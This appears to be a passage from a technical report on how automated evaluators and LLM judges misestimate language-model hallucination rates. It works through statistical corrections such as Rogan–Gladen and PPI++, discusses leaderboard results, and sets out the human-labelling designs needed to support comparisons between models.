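Even a model that never hallucinates has a flagged rate of *f*, the evaluator's false-alarm rate, so improving truthfulness alone cannot bring the expected score below *f*.

RAGTruth-MARCO shows this floor almost directly, because only 0.6% of the claims in GPT-4's answers there were hallucinated. The evaluator, gpt-3.5-turbo, flagged 13.9% of the claims. Even if it caught every real hallucination, it must have wrongly flagged at least 13.4% of the sound claims. A model that wrote like GPT-4 but never hallucinated would therefore have scored between 13% and 14%, and a developer who relied on this evaluator would have thought that many hallucinations remained to be fixed.

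The floor also differs between models, as Bespoke-7B's false alarms did on the same dataset. Across all six systems, gpt-3.5-turbo wrongly flagged about 25% of sound claims, so a floor measured on all of them together would have been nearly twice the floor for GPT-4 alone.

Real progress is also hard to detect when hallucinations are already rare. Suppose an evaluator catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 3% of sound claims. If a developer halves the true hallucination rate from 2% to 1%, the flagged rate falls only from 4.5% to 3.8%, which readers could easily mistake for a lack of progress.

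Even a model that never hallucinates will have a higher measured hallucination rate for whole responses than for single sentences. If an evaluator wrongly flags 5% of sound sentences, and its errors are independent, about 23% of flawless five-sentence summaries will contain at least one flagged sentence.

People can detect this problem with little effort by reading a sample of the flagged outputs. At most 4% of gpt-3.5-turbo's flags on GPT-4's answers can have been right, so reading fifty of them would have been enough to expose the problem. The same check can show that a task is not solved. If an evaluator flags 10% of outputs and people confirm 60% of a random sample of those flags, the true rate is probably around 6% or higher, however many hallucinations the evaluator missed. Showing that a task is solved is harder, because the evaluator may have missed hallucinations in the outputs it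 passed.

### How Vectara's leaderboard ran out of room

Hallucination rates fell close to zero, for example, on the leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells hallucination-detection software. Each model summarizes the same set of articles. A classifier called HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, scores each summary between 0 and 1 for consistency with its article. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and the published rate is the share of summaries that count as hallucinations. Refusals don't count towards the rate, so the leaderboard also lists how often each model answered.

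By August 2025, Vectara's *hallucination-leaderboard* listed 25 models with hallucination rates below 2%. The lowest was 0.6%, for AntGroup's Finix-S1-32B. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had 1.4%, GPT-4o had 1.5% and the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo had 1.9%. The tiny Qwen3-0.6B had 3.7%, slightly lower than Claude Opus 4.1 at 4.2%. Claude's summaries were much longer (107 words on average against 65), which gave it more chances to make an error.

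The test had 1,000 documents, too few to separate the top models. A rate of 0.6% is about six summaries, and the 95% interval around it runs from roughly 0.2% to 1.3%, which includes the scores of the next eleven models.

If HHEM flagged only 0.6% of a model's summaries, it wrongly flagged at most about 0.6% of the sound ones, so a high false-alarm rate can't be the problem here. But the score doesn't show how many hallucinations HHEM missed. Assuming every flag was right, the true rate was 1.2% if HHEM caught half of the hallucinations and 6% if it caught one in ten.

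### Were the low scores true?

A low score can be false because the evaluator misses errors. It can also be accurate but misleading, because the test is too easy to represent the task. Most of the old documents were short articles from the CNN and Daily Mail corpus, which is also the source of one part of RAGTruth. Human labels exist for six models on that part, and all six, in some version, were on the old board. The table compares the shares of summaries with a hallucination, using the human-labelled rates that Godbole and Jia report:

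| Model | Human labels, RAGTruth | HHEM, old leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4 | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.3% | 5.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 12.0% | 10.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.4% | 11.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.8% | 9.5% |

The comparison is rough because the articles and prompts differ, and the model versions may differ too. Still, people also found very few hallucinations in the GPT models' summaries, which suggests that HHEM's low rates for those models were mostly accurate and that short news articles are easy to summarize. For the two weakest models, HHEM's rates are much lower than the human ones. HHEM may have missed hallucinations, or it may have scored a newer version of Mistral-7B.

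There is also evidence that HHEM and similar tools struggle with subtler errors. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) examine the limits of current detectors, including HHEM. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model relevant documents to answer from.) Six of the ten researchers list the company behind HHEM as an affiliation, so the criticism comes partly from HHEM's developer.

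One earlier project had people, most of them experts in hallucination detection, label summaries that ten models had written of the leaderboard's articles. The project used the summaries on which automated detectors disagreed most, because detectors can already handle obvious cases. When two detectors give opposite verdicts, one of them must be wrong, so their accuracies on those items average exactly 50%, however good both are elsewhere. A poor score on hard cases shows that detectors miss some errors, but not how common those errors are in ordinary summaries.

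A hallucination rate of exactly zero may also be a poor target, because a model's rate depends on whether two of the experts' categories are counted. One covers questionable cases, where the answer may depend on whom you ask. The other covers benign hallucinations, which go beyond the article but which a reader would accept or even welcome.

To do better on hard cases, Tamber and colleagues built FaithJudge, an LLM judge whose prompt includes examples of hallucinations that people have marked. GPT-4o's hallucination rate rose from 1.5% on HHEM's leaderboard to 15.9% on FaithJudge's, and o3-mini-high's rose from 0.8% to 12.5%. DeepSeek's R1-0528 rose only from 7.7% to 9.8%, so it moved from well behind both OpenAI models to ahead of them.

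The two leaderboards use different texts, so these figures can't show how much of the increase comes from hallucinations that HHEM would have missed. FaithJudge's rates also measure how often outputs are flagged, so some of the increase could be false alarms. But a reader who took 0.8% as a sign that o3-mini-high had nearly stopped hallucinating would have been relying heavily on one classifier and one set of news articles.

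### New documents, a new order

In late 2025, Vectara replaced the documents because, it said, the top models' scores on the old board were too close together to separate well, and models could now handle much longer inputs. The new set has more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, in fields such as law, medicine, finance and technology. About half are complex texts like electronics manuals. Vectara keeps the new articles private. It had taken most of the old ones from a public corpus and published the old summaries, so developers could have tuned their models to them.

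Hallucination rates rose sharply. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate at launch, at 3.3%. Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%.

The order changed too. On the old board, gpt-oss-120b (2.4%) was slightly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (2.9%), which was in 44th place. On the new one, Flash-Lite came first with 3.3%, and gpt-oss-120b was above 10%. With this many articles, chance moves Flash-Lite's rate by only about 0.4 points either way, so it can't explain a gap of nearly 7 points.

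Vectara also rewrote the prompt, instructing models not to infer anything and to keep each summary within 20% of the article's length. Summaries of long articles can still be long under that limit, and longer summaries tend to raise a hallucination rate calculated per summary.

The higher scores are good evidence that the old test no longer represented the range of documents people want summarized. They are weaker evidence about how often the models hallucinate. Measured rates were higher for long and complex articles, which could be because models make more mistakes on them or because such articles are harder for a classifier to check, leading to more false alarms. The announcement reports no human labels for the new summaries that could distinguish between these explanations.

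The same doubt applies to the poor results of several reasoning models. These models may add more of their own inferences, which the prompt forbids, or they may paraphrase more and so cause more false alarms.

### What would support the word "solved"

To claim that a task is solved, a developer needs human labels on a random sample of the best system's outputs. The sample has to include outputs that the evaluator passed, because any hallucinations it missed are among them. The developer can use evaluator scores to choose which systems to label, but labeling the top few is safer than labeling only the first, in case the evaluator missed more of the first system's hallucinations than the others'.

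Even a sample with no errors leaves some doubt about the true rate. If that rate were 1%, the chance of finding no hallucinations in 300 independent outputs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding none in 300 therefore rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. When *n* labelled outputs contain no errors, the upper limit is roughly 3 / *n*. Confirming a rate below 0.6%, the best score on the old leaderboard, would take about 500 summaries with no errors, and confirming a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000. One error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three errors raise it to about 2.6%.

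This calculation assumes that the labels are right. If annotators notice only 80% of hallucinations, 300 clean outputs are consistent with a true rate as high as about 1.25%. It also assumes that the outputs are independent. Three hundred claims from 15 summaries carry much less information than one claim from each of 300 summaries, because errors cluster in hard documents and 15 documents may include few of those.

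Human labels don't make up for easy inputs, either. Human annotators found hallucinations in only 1.5% of GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. In TofuEval-MediaSum, other annotators found hallucinations in at least 37.5% of the conversation summaries from each of six systems, including GPT-3.5-turbo. The two groups followed different guidelines, but that is unlikely to explain a 25-fold difference. A developer who had labelled only the news summaries could fairly have said that the model had nearly solved summarizing short news articles. To say the same of summarization in general, the developer would have to repeat the labelling on new inputs that are longer, more technical or different in kind.

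## Can a statistical correction replace checking each model?

Labelling outputs by hand is slow, so developers would like to reuse the labels when they test later models. Comparing the human labels with the evaluator's shows how often the evaluator is wrong. If those error rates stay the same for a later model, a formula can turn the share of its outputs that the evaluator flags into an estimate of its true hallucination rate. The outputs labelled by both humans and the evaluator are called a calibration set. Several correction methods use one, and they fail in different ways when it comes from a model other than the one being tested.

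### Solving for the true rate

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests in 1978. Since the expected flagged rate is *f* + (*s* − *f*)·*h*, anyone who knows *s* and *f* can solve for *h*:

h = (q − f) / (s − f)

The evaluator in the first section's table catches 80% of hallucinated claims and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. The formula recovers the true rate of 10% from the flagged rate of 12.5%, since (0.125 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.10.

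In practice, *s* and *f* are themselves estimates from a limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues recommend the correction for LLM judges together with a confidence interval that allows for this. In this report's notation, the variance behind the interval is roughly:

Var(h) ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + h²·s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − h)²·f(1 − f)/m₀] / J²

Here *n* is the number of claims that only the evaluator has labelled, and the calibration set contains *m*₁ hallucinated and *m*₀ sound claims. Running the evaluator on more claims shrinks the first term, but only more human labels shrink the other two. Dividing by *J*² makes the interval very wide when the evaluator is weak. Lee and colleagues also adjust the interval slightly for small samples. In their simulations with 200 calibration items, it contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

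A corrected score can still be less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. If the calibration set is the 1,000 claims in the first section's table and the evaluator labels 10,000 more, the formula gives a hallucination rate of 10%, plus or minus 2.2 points. Human labellers counted 100 hallucinations in the 1,000 claims, which gives 10%, plus or minus 1.9 points, without the evaluator.

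Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected score is more precise than human labels alone. By their formula, an evaluator that is right about 95% of sound claims and 95% of hallucinated ones helps only if the true hallucination rate is between about 6% and 94%. One that is right 99% of the time helps above about 1%. They also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers, and for all seven the human votes alone would have been more precise. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to help.

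### Moving the threshold

Another correction changes the evaluator's individual verdicts instead of its total. Godbole and Jia tried this with Bespoke-7B by changing the score threshold for counting a claim as supported, which is usually 0.5. A higher threshold flags more claims, which raises both sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. They looked for the threshold that brought the evaluator's flagged rate on the calibration set closest to the human rate, so that its misses and false alarms cancelled out. The method needs a score, so it doesn't work with an LLM judge that returns only a label.

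The errors cancel only at the hallucination rate of the calibration set. Suppose that, after tuning, an evaluator catches 73 of 100 hallucinated claims and wrongly flags 27 of 900 sound ones. It flags 100 claims in total, which matches the true number of hallucinations. With the same error rates, it would flag 6.5% of the claims from a model with a true rate of 5%, and 17% from a model with a true rate of 20%. Both estimates are close to the truth and rank the models correctly, but the gap between them is 10.5 points instead of 15.

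### Adding the average error back

Prediction-powered inference, which dates from 2023, needs neither *s* nor *f*. Write 1 for a claim labelled hallucinated and 0 for one labelled sound. On the labelled claims, subtract the evaluator's label from the human one and average the results to get *d*. Then add *d* to the evaluator's flagged rate on the unlabelled claims:

h = q + d

For a comparison, each model has its own *d*:

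h_A − h_B = (q_A − q_B) + (d_A − d_B)

Models A and B from the second section show how this works. A is truly better, with a rate of 6% against 9%, but the evaluator wrongly flags 8% of A's sound claims and only 2% of B's. Suppose that it labels 10,000 claims from each model and that people label another 500 from each:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate on the 10,000 claims | 12.3% | 9.0% |
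| Hallucinated by human labels, of 500 | 30 | 45 |
| Flagged by the evaluator, of the same 500 | 62 | 45 |
| Average human-minus-evaluator difference, *d* | −6.4 points | 0 |
| Corrected rate | 5.9% | 9.0% |

The raw scores put A behind by 3.3 points. The corrected difference is 3.3 − 6.4, or −3.1 points, which is close to the truth and in the right direction. But the estimate is not very precise, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 3.2 points, barely narrower than the plus or minus 3.3 that the human labels alone would have given.

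A tuned version, PPI++, does better by giving the evaluator less weight when its labels are less informative. It starts from the human rate on the labelled claims and adds a fraction, *λ*, of the difference between the evaluator's flagged rates on the unlabelled and labelled claims:

h = h_labelled + λ·(q_unlabelled − q_labelled)

If the evaluator is useless, the *λ* that minimizes variance is close to zero, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. In the example, tuning *λ* for each model narrows the interval to about 2.4 points either way, which is enough to show that A is better.

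*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the precision of these methods when the labelled items are a random sample of the items under test. In large samples, even the untuned version of PPI++ provably has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the evaluator is perfect. With yes-or-no labels, no method of this general kind is more precise than PPI++ at its best *λ*. In simulations with an evaluator that was right only 60% of the time, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

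They also tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, using 41 to 49 human votes per pair for calibration. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 76 to 96 points wide out of a possible 100 with Rogan–Gladen, and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. The human votes alone would give an interval at most about 26 points wide. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, had *J* between 0.14 and 0.46, and at that quality, using them did not reduce the number of human votes needed.

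### Can one calibration set serve every model?

The corrections described so far use labelled outputs from the model whose rate they correct. This model-specific calibration requires labelling a new sample for every model. Shared calibration requires much less labelling because it estimates the evaluator's errors once and applies those estimates to all the models.

Lee and colleagues give the best argument for sharing a calibration between models. They assume that the evaluator's verdict depends only on whether an output is truly right or wrong, so *s* and *f* stay the same as the hallucination rate changes. Suppose the true rate is 10% for the calibration model and 30% for a new model. An evaluator with *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05 flags 12.5% of the first model's outputs and 27.5% of the second's. Rogan–Gladen converts the 27.5% to the correct 30%. Prediction-powered inference would reuse the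 calibration model's correction of −2.5 points and report 25%, because the evaluator's average error changes with the hallucination rate even when *s* and *f* stay the same.

The assumption often fails, as it did when Bespoke-7B checked GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B on RAGTruth-MARCO. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes a case in which it has to fail. Suppose a judge answers 84% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models against its own answers. One model gets all of those right and another 4% of the set, for a total of 88%. A second model gets all of those right and another 8%, for a total of 92%. The judge marks the additional correct answers wrong, and it marks each model's errors correct because it made the same errors. It therefore gives the first model 96% and the second 92%, which reverses their true order.

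An evaluator that agrees closely with human labels can still rank two models in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues show that an evaluator that agrees with people on 95% of a model's outputs can misstate that model's hallucination rate by up to 5 percentage points in either direction. If it overstates one model's rate and understates the other's, it could reverse a true gap of almost 10 points.

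Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, works out what shared calibration does to a comparison when the error rates differ. With the same *s* and *f* for both models, *f* cancels and the corrected difference is simply:

h_A − h_B = (q_A − q_B) / J

Whenever *J* is positive, the corrected difference has the same sign as the raw difference. A shared Rogan–Gladen correction therefore can't fix a wrong ranking of two models and can only enlarge the raw gap, including any part that comes from unequal treatment. In the example, calibrating on B's outputs gives a *J* of 0.78, which increases B's false lead from 3.3 points to 4.2.

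Fiedler's formula for the error that this adds to A's corrected rate, rewritten for hallucinations, is:

error = [(1 − h_A)(f_A − f_B) + h_A(s_A − s_B)] / J_B

In the example, this is 0.94 × 6 / 0.78, or about 7.2 points, so A's estimated rate is 13.2% instead of 6%. With the same difference in false alarms and a *J* of 0.3, the error would be almost 19 points. Switching to PPI++ doesn't avoid the problem. Fiedler shows that with shared calibration, even when the error rates are equal, the PPI++ estimate is unbiased only if *λ* equals 1/*J*, which turns it into the Rogan–Gladen formula.

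Some newer methods relax this assumption. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and lets them vary between groups of outputs. That would help to the extent that the groups capture what makes one model's outputs harder to judge than another's.

### A test with a known answer

Fiedler tested the corrections on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, so his results concern correct answers rather than hallucination. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler used the benchmark's answer key as the ground truth.

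He used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for the test. For shared calibration he took the true labels from Qwen's answers only, as if Qwen were an older model with existing labels and Gemma a new competitor. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets:

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
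| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, model-specific, twice the labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, model-specific, same number of labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
| PPI++, model-specific, twice the labels | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

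In biology, Gemma was the better model, but it was well behind Qwen in the raw scores. Mistral Large rejected 25% of Gemma's correct answers and only 1% of Qwen's. Shared calibration divided the false gap by Qwen's *J* of 0.38, which made it more than two and a half times as large. The interval around the result was far from zero, so a developer would have confidently named the wrong model as better. In mathematics, where the two models were nearly tied, Qwen had a significant lead in both the raw scores and the shared calibration results.

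PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead of Qwen in biology but overstated the gap, and neither of its intervals included the true 4.8 points. Fiedler links this to the judge's poor quality, but the choice of calibration questions probably mattered more. His published error rates fit a labelled calibration set in which Gemma answered 193 of 239 questions correctly and Qwen 163, a gap of 12.6 points. PPI++ relies mostly on the calibration set when the judge is this weak, and Gemma's lead happened to be much larger there than on the test questions.

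The pattern was similar with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, and in two more subjects, law and engineering. Across all eight comparisons, the interval contained the true difference twice with the raw scores, twice with shared calibration, and seven times with PPI++ using the same number of labels as shared calibration. These judges may look worse than ordinary graders would, because rejecting a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning counts as a judge's error.

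### Two warning signs

Fiedler recommends that anyone who publishes corrected scores also report the evaluator's *J* for each model and the difference between the two values, all with confidence intervals. A low *J* means the corrections are unstable, and a large difference means the models can't share a calibration set. In his simulations, when *J* was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, shared calibration was less accurate than no correction.

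In biology, both warning signs were clear. Mistral Large's *J* was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference was far from zero. In mathematics, the values were 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for the difference (−0.25 to +0.02) included zero, but shared calibration still produced a confident wrong answer. Fiedler therefore treats a difference near zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing calibration.

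An evaluator can also treat two models unequally even when *J* is the same for both. If its sensitivity and false-alarm rate are both 5 points higher on one model, *J* doesn't differ, but the shared correction is off by 5 points divided by *J*.

When hallucinations are rare, the difference in *J* is also very noisy, because *s* is estimated from so few claims. With 500 labelled claims from each of models A and B, the difference in *J* is −6 points, plus or minus 19. The difference in false-alarm rates alone is 6 points, plus or minus 3, which is clear evidence of a problem. Developers would do better to also report *f* for each model.

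### What happened when one system calibrated the others

The MMLU-Pro results come from one pair of models. Godbole and Jia tested shared calibration on actual hallucination labels, with Bespoke-7B as the evaluator and the six systems in RAGTruth. They used one system's labels for calibration, corrected the flagged rates of the other five, and measured how far these were from the human rates. The first four columns of figures average the results over the choice of calibration system, and the last uses GPT-3.5-turbo alone. All figures are mean errors in percentage points:

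| RAGTruth subset | No correction | Rogan–Gladen | Threshold tuned for zero bias | Threshold tuned for balanced accuracy | Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 65.6 |
| Recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| MARCO | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 | 22.9 |
| Yelp | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 | 52.8 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction, which Godbole and Jia call "adjusted counts", made the estimates worse on three of the four subsets and better on MARCO, where false alarms had inflated every system's rate. Tuning the threshold for zero bias improved the estimates on all four, perhaps because this method never divides by an uncertain *J*. Tuning it for balanced accuracy always made them worse, because it raises sensitivity slightly but adds false alarms, which outweigh that gain when nearly all claims are sound.

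Even the best method left errors large enough to matter when systems have similar rates. After tuning for zero bias, the worst error for a single system averaged 4 points on CNN/Daily Mail and 13 on Yelp. Godbole and Jia report how far the corrected rates were from the human ones, but not whether the corrected rates ranked the systems correctly.

The worst results came from calibrating on GPT-3.5-turbo, which had the lowest hallucination rate on every subset except MARCO. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated claims that the evaluator catches, so a model that rarely hallucinates leaves few claims from which to estimate it. If 1% of a model's claims are hallucinated, 500 labelled claims will contain about five hallucinations. If the evaluator catches three of them, its sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

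The CNN/Daily Mail figures show how a poor estimate of sensitivity can distort the correction. They are consistent with a calibration set containing only six hallucinated claims, of which Bespoke-7B caught one. Its estimated sensitivity is therefore 17%, although it caught 63% of hallucinated claims across all six systems. With a false-alarm rate of about 2%, the estimated *J* is 0.15, so the correction subtracts the false-alarm rate and multiplies the rest by almost seven. Bespoke-7B flagged 15.7% of Llama-2-13B's claims, which the correction would raise to about 93%, compared with a human-labelled rate of 9.6%.

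Godbole and Jia advise against calibrating on the system with the lowest error rate. But a developer's newest model is often the one that hallucinates least. Calibrating Rogan–Gladen on that model gives a poor estimate of *s*, and calibrating on an older, weaker model means assuming again that the evaluator has the same error rates on both models. Prediction-powered inference avoids this choice because it doesn't estimate *s*, but it needs labeled outputs from each model.

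### How many human labels can an evaluator save?

If every model needs its own labels, the remaining benefit of the evaluator is that it might reduce how many. Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on this saving for methods that are unbiased and use randomly chosen labels. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the human and evaluator labels on a model's outputs. However many outputs the evaluator labels, each human label can do the work of at most

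1 / (1 − ρ²)

human labels used alone. PPI++ reaches this limit when the evaluator has labelled a very large number of outputs.

They then show that the limit is at most 2 whenever the evaluator's agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the tested model's own score. For hallucination, the second condition means that the evaluator mislabels claims at least as often as the model hallucinates. When both conditions hold, no such method can save more than half of the human labels. If the evaluator makes only half as many errors as the model, the limit rises to 4.

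In the running example, the evaluator saves less human labeling on A, the better model. It mislabels about 9% of A's claims, more than A's 6% hallucination rate, and each human label combined with the evaluator is worth at most 1.4 labels used alone. For B, it mislabels under 4% of claims, and each human label is worth up to 2.5.

When a model rarely hallucinates, combining human labels with an evaluator only slightly reduces the number of labels needed. On RAGTruth-MARCO, people found hallucinations in 0.6% of GPT-4's claims, while Bespoke-7B flagged 4.3%. Even if those flags included every real hallucination, 100 human labels combined with the evaluator would have given an estimate at most as precise as about 116 human labels alone.

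Dorner and colleagues also calculated the limit on real benchmarks. On MMLU, where one model's answers served as the key for marking another's, the limit stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 judged chatbot answers in place of experts, it came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no raised the limit somewhat. It then slightly exceeded 2 when Llama-3.1-405B judged a model about 5% less accurate than itself, but not when Llama-3.1-405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

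The strongest judges of 2026 are much better than these, but the tested models have improved too, and the limit depends on how the evaluator's error rate compares with the tested model's. Larger reductions in labeling are possible where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. This may be true of checking a short claim against a supplied document, provided that the evaluator makes far fewer errors than the model. Selecting outputs to label by a better method than random sampling can also help, but in Dorner and colleagues' tests on strong models, dividing the outputs into groups first rarely cut the number of labels needed by more than half either.

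## How should people check the outputs, and how far can their labels be trusted?

A claim that one model hallucinates less than another therefore needs human labels on outputs from both. Godbole and Jia ask for this check but mostly leave its design open, and a careless check can hide the evaluator's mistakes or add new ones.

### Choosing the outputs to read

Both models should answer the same prompts, because some prompts are much harder than others. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), three small open models answered the same 300 questions, and annotators labelled all 900 answers. The models' hallucination rates ranged from 38% for Gemma-2-9B to 51% for Mistral-7B. Rates varied more between question sets, from about 30% on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA to 72% on HotpotQA. Raising HotpotQA's share of one model's questions by 10 percentage points would have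 added about 4 points to that model's rate.

People should then label a random sample of each model's outputs, including some that the evaluator passed. In the first section's table, the evaluator flags 125 of 1,000 claims, and 80 of those flags are correct. Someone who reads only the flagged claims will find the false alarms and lower the estimate from 12.5% to 8%. The true rate is 10%, because another 20 hallucinations are among the 875 claims that nobody read.

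Checking only the claims an evaluator flags does the most harm when the evaluator misses one model's hallucinations more often than the other's. On TofuEval-MediaSum, people who read every claim that gpt-4-turbo flagged for Model-Extra would have found at most a third of its hallucinations, and removing any false alarms would have made the model look even better.

The two groups don't have to be sampled at the same rate, as long as the estimate gives each its proper weight:

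h = q × (share of flagged claims that people confirm) + (1 − q) × (share of passed claims that people find hallucinated)

For the table, this is 0.125 × 0.64 + 0.875 × 0.023, or 10%. Labelling 100 flagged and 100 passed claims would give a 95% interval of about ±2.8 points, compared with ±4.2 points for 200 claims chosen at random from the whole set.

Godbole and Jia also suggest sampling claims with different amounts of copied wording, and testing claims that draw on distant parts of a long document. This is a good way to find an evaluator's weak spots, but a sample that overrepresents difficult claims will overstate the evaluator's error rates unless the calculation weights each kind of claim by how often it normally occurs.

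### Hiding the model and the verdict

Annotators who know which model wrote an answer may judge it more kindly or more harshly. Whoever runs the check should remove the models' names, shuffle the outputs and have the same annotators label both models' answers. Style can still reveal which model wrote an answer, so removing distinctive formatting also helps.

Annotators should also give their own verdicts before they see the evaluator's. People who see a verdict first may accept it without checking carefully, which makes the evaluator seem more accurate than it is. For *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), two native speakers of each language independently labelled texts without seeing the existing hallucination labels. They trained with examples beforehand and settled their disagreements by discussion. The annotators who corrected errors in two logic datasets for *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) couldn't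 see the outputs of the models under test, so those outputs couldn't bias them towards one model's way of reasoning.

Annotators also need a rule for claims that the evidence doesn't settle. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators checked claims from model responses and recorded the web address and passage behind each judgment. Of 1,913 claims, the evidence refuted 13% and was insufficient to decide another 29%. The hallucination rate is 13% if only refuted claims count and 42% if undecided ones count too. A developer who chose the rule after seeing the results could pick the one that favoured its own model.

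Written evidence also makes disagreements easier to resolve, because an adjudicator can look at the passage instead of counting votes. The published result should give four numbers for each model: the hallucinated claims the evaluator flagged, the hallucinated claims it passed, the sound claims it flagged, and the sound claims it passed. Readers can calculate *s* and *f* from these numbers, after weighting them if the sample was uneven.

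### One agreement figure for several models

Many papers report only how often people agreed with the evaluator overall. In *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied models that call outside software tools. Such a model hallucinates if, for example, it picks an irrelevant tool or invents a value such as a user ID. GPT-4o and some fixed rules labelled the calls. Annotators then checked 150 labels, 50 from each of three categories, on calls by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA3.1. They agreed with 139 (92.7%).

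The sample sensibly included 50 calls that the evaluator had passed, four of them wrongly. But the paper doesn't break down the 11 errors by model. If each model supplied 50 of the cases, the errors could have been spread evenly, or all 11 could have involved one model, which would mean the evaluator was right 78% of the time on that model and 100% on the others.

The check also leaves out the models behind the paper's main claim. Xu and colleagues report that their training method, Relign, cut Llama 3.1's tool hallucination rate from 50.8% to 14.6%. GPT-4o's verdicts helped select the training examples, so a Relign-trained model may have learned to make mistakes that GPT-4o misses. Evaluator error is unlikely to explain the whole 36-point fall, but it could have made the fall look larger than it was, and we can't tell from the 92.7% by how much.

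A much smaller check found a fault because it covered every system. In *FATHOMS-RAG*, Hildebrand, Taylor and colleagues (2025) tested 16 systems on 93 questions about scientific papers. The systems were six open models, each run in two setups (LlamaIndex and Docling), and four commercial models. The grader labelled an answer a hallucination if it lacked any required phrase and read like a statement instead of an abstention. A reviewer then rated agreement with the grader's hallucination labels from 1 to 5, using three random answers from each system.

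The average rating was high, at 4.53, but it was only 3.94 for LlamaIndex, compared with 4.75 for the commercial models and 4.89 for Docling. Hildebrand and colleagues found that the grader didn't recognise wording like "the provided excerpt does not contain" as an abstention. Such wording appeared in two of the 18 sampled LlamaIndex answers.

This fault could change the comparison between LlamaIndex and Docling. For the six open models, the grader reported an average hallucination rate of 54.5% with LlamaIndex and 45.5% with Docling. If it misread two in every 18 LlamaIndex answers as hallucinations, it overstated the LlamaIndex rate by about 11 points, more than the 9-point gap. With only 18 answers, the share it misread could plausibly range from 1% to 35%. The commercial models' lead is safer, since their rates were between 20% and 31%.

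The check had weaknesses too. It used only one reviewer, who saw the grader's verdict before rating it. Three answers per system were enough to expose an obvious fault but far too few to measure an error rate.

### How many labels a comparison needs

A developer can also compare the models using human labels alone. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, the number of independent claims needed from each model is roughly:

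n = 7.85 × [h_A(1 − h_A) + h_B(1 − h_B)] / (h_A − h_B)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The gap is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the amount of checking. The last column of the table assumes 20 claims per answer.

| True rates | Independent claims per model | Claims per model, 20 from each answer |
|---|---|---|
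| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 6,300 |
| 6% and 9% | 1,200 | 3,300 |
| 6% and 12% | 350 | 960 |
| 6% and 18% | 110 | 300 |

Claims from the same answer count for less because they tend to be right or wrong together. An annotator who has found several errors in an answer about an obscure person has mostly learned that the person is obscure. Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which the sample has to grow:

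design effect = 1 + (m − 1)·r

Here *m* is the number of claims labelled per answer, and *r* is the correlation between claims from the same answer. In an example from the first section, one prompt in ten had a 10% error rate and the others had no errors, which makes *r* about 0.09. With 20 claims per answer, the design effect is about 2.7, so 1,000 claims from 50 answers carry as much information as about 370 independent ones. The table also uses this value of *r*, but real values will vary with the task.

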